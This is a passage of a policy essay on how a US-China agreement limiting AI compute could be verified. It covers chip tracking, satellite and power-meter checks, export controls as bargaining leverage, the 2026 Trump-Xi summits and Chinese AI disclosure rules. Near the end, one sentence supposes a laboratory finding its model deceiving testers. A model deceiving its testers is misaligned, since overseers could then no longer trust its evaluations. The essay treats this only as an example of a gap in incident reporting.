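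Scher and colleagues reach similar conclusions by judgement instead of a test. They think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Enforcing their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore depend on domestic authorities to find the smaller groups of chips, and foreign governments would have to check that those authorities were making a real effort. All these estimates are less certain if the owner is trying to hide the site. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

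Satellites are at least as useful for finding Chinese chips as American ones, and may be slightly more useful because SMIC's older manufacturing process probably makes its chips use more electricity for the same work. But satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building or what they are computing, so inspectors would need the right to enter suspicious undeclared sites. They lacked this right in Iraq before the Additional Protocol.

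### Checking what declared chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods for checking how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. The researchers, most of whom work at RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 18 experts. The paper calls the methods "layers" because each could in principle verify compliance if the others failed. One uses features inside the chips, two use instruments attached from outside, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

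The method that works inside the chip would allow it to start only with approved software, which would sign a record of the programs the chip runs. Inspectors would compare those records with the operator's declaration. This method would give them the most complete view of the chip's work, but they would have to trust the designer and the factory. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a serious obstacle, especially between the United States and China. Huawei has worked on similar security features, but American inspectors would have little reason to rely on them.

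Using American chips wouldn't remove this obstacle, because China would have to trust the records too, and it has already raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20. Baker and colleagues also doubt that today's AI chips are secure enough for this purpose. If inspectors needed more secure chips, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure on-chip methods were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought two to five more years was a reasonable estimate. China's switch to its own chips would therefore remove only a possible future form of oversight.

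Both governments could examine the design of an instrument that sits outside the chip, so it matters less who made the chip. One kind would copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange. Another would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, to see whether the declared work accounts for all of the chips' time. For example, DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for training V3, which would keep its 2,048 chips busy for 57 days. If power meters had shown 90 days of heavy use, then

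2,048 × 24 × 90 − 2,788,000 ≈ 1.6 million chip-hours

would have been missing from the declaration.

Inspectors would also rerun random parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the results roughly matched. If the training used Chinese chips, the inspectors would need either Huawei chips, which might contain hidden functions, or a version of the code that ran on their own hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest making the operator convert the code, then comparing the results from both kinds of chip. Inspectors could also imitate the Huawei chip in software, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said this would cost about 10,000 times as much, making it practical only for tiny samples.

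External instruments are less precise than records from inside the chip. If they accounted for 99% of the work done on the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate for China, the other 1% would be the work of 28,000 H100-equivalents. Those could perform 10²⁵ operations in about ten days if they were all in one place. An error of that size would matter less if the limit were 10²⁷ operations. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Inspectors might need millions of sensors, and a device that copied all traffic between chips would require changes to the surrounding hardware.

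Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler restriction. Inspectors would allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow links between groups. Each group could run a finished model for users, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code, and the method should work with any maker's chips. However, it would probably burden Huawei's customers more than Nvidia's, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them.

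The methods that rely on people don't depend on the chips. The published papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, three leading American models of 2023 and 2024, each list between 287 and 1,254 contributors, any of whom might reveal a violation. A domestic supply chain would add many more people with relevant knowledge, such as engineers in chip factories. But they would all live under Chinese law, and inspectors could interview or protect them only with the state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer people to be involved as AI automates more of the work.

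### Which methods need consent or American chips

Chinese-made chips would affect these methods very differently.

| Method | Does the inspected state have to agree? | Which chips does it work for? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | No | Any, at large sites |
| National intelligence | No | Any |
| Foreign sellers' records | No | Foreign-made chips |
| Location from response times | The owner has to keep the chip connected | Chips whose built-in keys the inspector trusts |
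| Counts at the factory | Yes, if the factory is on its territory | Any |
| Visits and random returns | Yes | Any on a reliable register |
| Signed records from inside the chip | Yes | Chips whose maker both sides trust |
| External instruments and slower links | Yes | Any |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Yes, to work well | Any |

Without an agreement, American officials can learn about China's computing power from sellers' records, satellites and intelligence. If Chinese companies bought only Chinese chips, sellers' records and location checks on exported chips would no longer help.

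The change would matter much less under an agreement, because inspectors could still count chips, visit data centres, install instruments and interview staff. The one additional concession they would need from China is access to its chip factories, and whether Beijing would grant it is a political question.

### Whether chip supply will stay concentrated

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about tracking new chips because there are few suppliers, and they don't expect that to change much in the coming years. Both MIRI reports make a similar argument, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain.

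The assumption holds up well for market share, since Huawei produces only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But an agreement would limit absolute amounts, and the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 would be enough for 88 sites of 10,000 each. Chinese companies have also found ways, though usually worse ones, to do without TSMC, foreign HBM and ASML's most advanced machines.

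The proposals don't clearly separate two advantages of the present supply chain. There are few factories to watch, and almost all of the important ones are in countries that would help the United States watch them. A Chinese supply chain would remove that help but might still have fairly few factories. SMIC and Changxin dominate their stages of production in China, so inspectors at their advanced plants, and at any that Huawei runs, could probably track most of the country's output. This would become harder if more companies built their own factories.

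The controls affect the two advantages in opposite ways. They give Chinese companies a reason to move production to places where foreign officials can't demand records, but they also reduce the number of Chinese chips inspectors would have to find. If Patel and colleagues are right about the memory controls, that reduction may be in the millions in 2026.

Inspectors would benefit from starting early, because every year of unmonitored production adds chips that they would later have to trace. But missing some chips at first would not necessarily undermine an agreement permanently. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a hidden stock would steadily lose value if inspectors tracked everything China's factories made from then on.

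## The record of negotiations, and whether dependence gives leverage

Inspectors could enter Chinese chip factories only if Beijing agreed, and Beijing would want something in return. Critics of the export controls think the United States is giving up the influence it would need for such a deal, because a country that makes its own chips has little reason to make concessions for American ones. Defenders think the chip shortage caused by the controls would make China negotiate. By the end of November 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on AI development that the other could check.

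### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global trade and finance run through networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. They say a government with legal power over a hub can both collect information about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") and shut its adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by its result, a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

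One of Farrell and Newman's two main cases is SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The other case is the internet, where American agencies could monitor a lot of traffic but had weaker legal means of cutting users off. A government therefore needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions that can exploit it.

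Over time, cutting banks off from SWIFT makes them harder to monitor, because they send their payments some other way and SWIFT no longer has a record of them. Banks that still have access may also prepare to leave. When Western politicians talked of disconnecting Russia in 2014, its central bank started building its own messaging system. Farrell and Newman say that the overuse of these tools and the ways targeted states respond still need study.

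The chip industry has hubs of this kind, and most of them are subject to American law. The United States has used them as chokepoints, but they are less useful for monitoring. A bank uses SWIFT for every payment, so SWIFT has a continuing record of the bank's business, whereas Nvidia sells a chip only once and its sales records don't cover how the chip is used afterwards. Rented computing power is much more like SWIFT, so the November 2026 rule on remote access cut China off from the form of access that foreign companies could monitor most closely.

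### What chip sales revealed before 2022

Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before October 2022, so if selling chips gives outsiders useful oversight, it should have done so then. But most civilian buyers in China could get Nvidia's best chips without a licence, so they didn't have to tell the US government what the chips were for. Nvidia also sold many chips through server makers and distributors, and didn't necessarily know who their customers were.

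DeepSeek shows how little a sale could reveal. Its parent hedge fund bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, two years before DeepSeek existed, so even a perfect record of the purchase would have shown only that an investment firm owned many chips. Most people outside the industry first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, after it had published its models.

Outsiders learned more about the Chinese military's use of American chips from Chinese documents. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in public purchasing records of the People's Liberation Army, nearly all of them designed by American companies. China's dependence on American suppliers had not kept the chips from its military, and the researchers learned this without Nvidia's sales records.

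There is no public example of a government using chip sales records from this period to make Chinese AI safer. The US government used what it knew about suppliers' customers to restrict sales, as it did with Intel and Tianhe-2. Intelligence agencies may have used the records in other ways that remain secret.

But this is weaker evidence against selling than it looks. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes only in November 2023, so before 2022 few officials would have thought to look for dangerous training runs in a list of Nvidia's customers. A government could do more with such records today, especially if it required sellers to ask how customers would use the chips. Sellers would then need a way to make customers answer, such as refusing to sell to those who didn't.

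### Sell, deny or trade

Jensen Huang was the best-known advocate of selling until he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). He had told the Associated Press that the United States should protect national security but also "compete and grow our technology industry", ABC News reported in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for dependence more bluntly in July 2025, saying the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

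*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) makes a fuller version of the argument. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. According to Castro, Chinese developers five years earlier had overwhelmingly built their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. But companies can't plan a billion-dollar business around a product that the next rule change may take away, so many invested in Chinese alternatives, and every customer who leaves Nvidia helps fund its competitors.

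Castro is mainly concerned with American technological leadership and doesn't discuss inspection or AI safety agreements. Castro also accepts that Chinese agencies and industry associations have opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased the rules. This opposition makes it seriously difficult to restore dependence now, because the United States can't easily convince Beijing that a renewed supply of chips will last.

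The sell position also has a problem that existed before the controls. Dependence gives the seller leverage only if the seller might stop selling. If the United States could credibly promise never to cut China off, Chinese companies might stay with Nvidia, but American negotiators would have nothing to threaten. If the United States reserves the right to stop sales, a prudent customer looks for another supplier. Selling could still provide information without any threat, but the record before 2022 suggests that the information would be limited.

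Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends denying China advanced chips mostly as a way to keep the United States ahead. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and estimates that China's chip industry is "many years behind". If he is right, the controls have time to work before Chinese substitutes make them irrelevant.

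In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, block or delay its adversaries' access to chips, and use the resulting lead to gain military superiority. The coalition would combine these restrictions with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its main adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese AI companies, while Nvidia has a commercial interest in ending them.

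Amodei's strategy requires an offer to the adversary as well as a lead over it because, as Miller argued about nuclear sanctions, threats work only if restraint is rewarded. Bessent has described a lead to protect but has not named any Chinese concession that would end the restrictions. The strategy also assumes that an adversary would accept a weak position peacefully. China might instead spend even more on chips, or refuse inspections because they would reveal how far behind it was.

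A third group would give states access in return for accepting limits. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits with other states that do the same, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. His model was Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered help with civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe's plan starts with allies, and applying it to China would be much harder. But there is a small precedent from the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, when a Soviet physics institute accepted visits from ICL's staff to get British computers.

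In such a trade, the United States could offer chips, but China would keep any it had received if the deal collapsed. Chipmaking machines would be more valuable to Beijing, but they would help China become permanently independent. Rented computing power abroad is the safest offer because the operator can switch it off if China breaks the agreement, though Beijing might not value it much for the same reason.

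Neither government has a good reputation for keeping such bargains. American officials changed the terms for selling Nvidia's H20 several times in 2025, and Beijing has restricted rare-earth exports during trade disputes. A workable deal would therefore have to proceed in small steps, with each government checking what the other had done before giving up more.

### The meetings of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments didn't hold a second round of AI talks until September 2026, but Trump and Xi met three times that year.

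| Meeting | Reported result on AI | What remained open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Agreement to start talks between the governments | Dates and agenda |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each side has to report |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in major military decisions | What the guardrails are, and how the military pledge would work |

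The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but not AI or chips. The agreement to hold AI talks appears in press reports, including the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials held the talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting new limits on AI. On 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But at the White House the same day, Xi called for safeguards, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

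The two governments' accounts of the Washington summit agree on substance. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words in the fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Where the Chinese list has "AI", however, the fact sheet has "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and it adds that both leaders had agreed to use that term.

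*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security at talks before the summit. The published result is vaguer, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would tell the other. The channel could still be valuable in a crisis, for example if one government had to convince the other that a cyberattack came from an AI system nobody had ordered to attack. But it isn't a means of verification, because each government would decide for itself what to disclose.

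The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry objected the next day that the rule interfered with normal business between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted global supply chains, as Tao reported. The meeting still went ahead, and Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance. They also discussed superintelligence without settling what it meant. Trump said they would work out joint safety measures, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), which suggests that the measures did not exist yet.

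The next day, Bessent described the most specific result, an agreement between the two leaders that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". He said that competition over AI would not affect this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work in practice. It would also be extremely hard to check, because a weapon behaves the same way whether a person or a program gave the order. Xinhua's Russian-language account of the meeting says that Xi urged both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but presents this as his own appeal, not a joint commitment.

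### Whether the controls affected the talks

The dates offer little evidence that tighter controls stop China from discussing AI safety. In November 2023, about two weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries and the European Union on the risks of advanced AI. It attended the Geneva talks six months later. In 2026 Xi met Trump three days after the rule on remote access.

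China sometimes suspends security talks to punish the United States. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But it has answered chip controls mainly with trade measures. It brought a case at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after the United States announced new controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

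The controls may still have made the talks less productive. At Geneva the Chinese delegation used part of the meeting to object to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and more than two years passed before the next round. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators think the United States is interested in AI talks because it fears losing its lead. Anyone who believes this is unlikely to trust that American proposals for limits are really about safety. But an American presidential election and a trade war also came between the two rounds, so nobody can say how much of the delay the chip controls caused.

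There is better evidence that China will give something in return for relief from controls. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal in which China resumed rare-earth exports. That autumn the US agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms, while China suspended its new rare-earth controls.

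These deals show that the United States can bargain with export controls, but it used them to secure minerals. They also show that dependence can give both sides leverage. China had first cut the supply of minerals that American manufacturers needed, and American negotiators gave up controls to restore it. In September 2026, the White House said the two countries were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels".

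None of the official lists from 2026 links chip access to conduct in AI. The American government would have had to want such a link, and its public statements suggest it didn't. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected such regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

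This makes it hard to blame the controls for the lack of a verified agreement, or to credit them with bringing one closer. The talks so far would probably have produced similarly modest results without them. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating. The controls might matter much more in a serious negotiation over limits. But if Chinese chip production keeps growing, American negotiators could get less for lifting the controls with each year that passes without an offer.

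### What China discloses without a treaty

Chinese law already requires companies to tell their own government a good deal about AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service they offer the public that can influence public opinion, and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes a list of approved services, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. Foreigners can see the name of each service, the company behind it and when the regulator approved it, but not the test results.

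The tests cover only some of the risks that foreign governments worry about. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, many of which concern political content, discrimination or personal rights. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The registration rules also exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in mainland China. The register would therefore not reveal a secret training run to outsiders, and the Chinese regulator might not know about the run either.

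China also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour, under rules in force since November 2025. These reports would give Beijing information to pass on through the new channel. But the rules concern damage to networks and data, so a laboratory that found its model deceiving testers might not have to report it.

Outsiders learn a little more from companies' voluntary disclosures, though each company chooses what to leave out. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments to test their models for dangers and be more open about safety. No outside body enforces these commitments. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety evaluation, but it appeared eight months after the model's release. Chinese developers' technical reports tend to explain training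 methods in detail and safety tests briefly, if at all.

Published weights are more useful, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed. Outsiders can test a model's abilities, measure how often it helps with dangerous requests, and train it further to see whether its safeguards are easy to remove. But they can run these tests only after release, when anyone else can download the model too, and they can't learn from the weights which chips the developer used or what other models it has.

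DeepSeek and Z.ai were still releasing weights for strong models in 2026, but Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, even though it had built much of its reputation on open models. Companies have an obvious reason to keep a model closed if customers will pay for it. Alibaba's decision shows how quickly open weights could shrink as a source of information, though one decision is not a general retreat.

Chip shortages may encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. A developer that can't serve many users itself can still win them by letting other companies run its model, including on American chips outside China. If Chinese developers had plenty of computing power, more of them might sell access and keep the weights private. The controls could therefore help keep Chinese models open to inspection, but the developers also publish for prestige and to attract researchers, and nobody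 has measured how much the shortage contributes.
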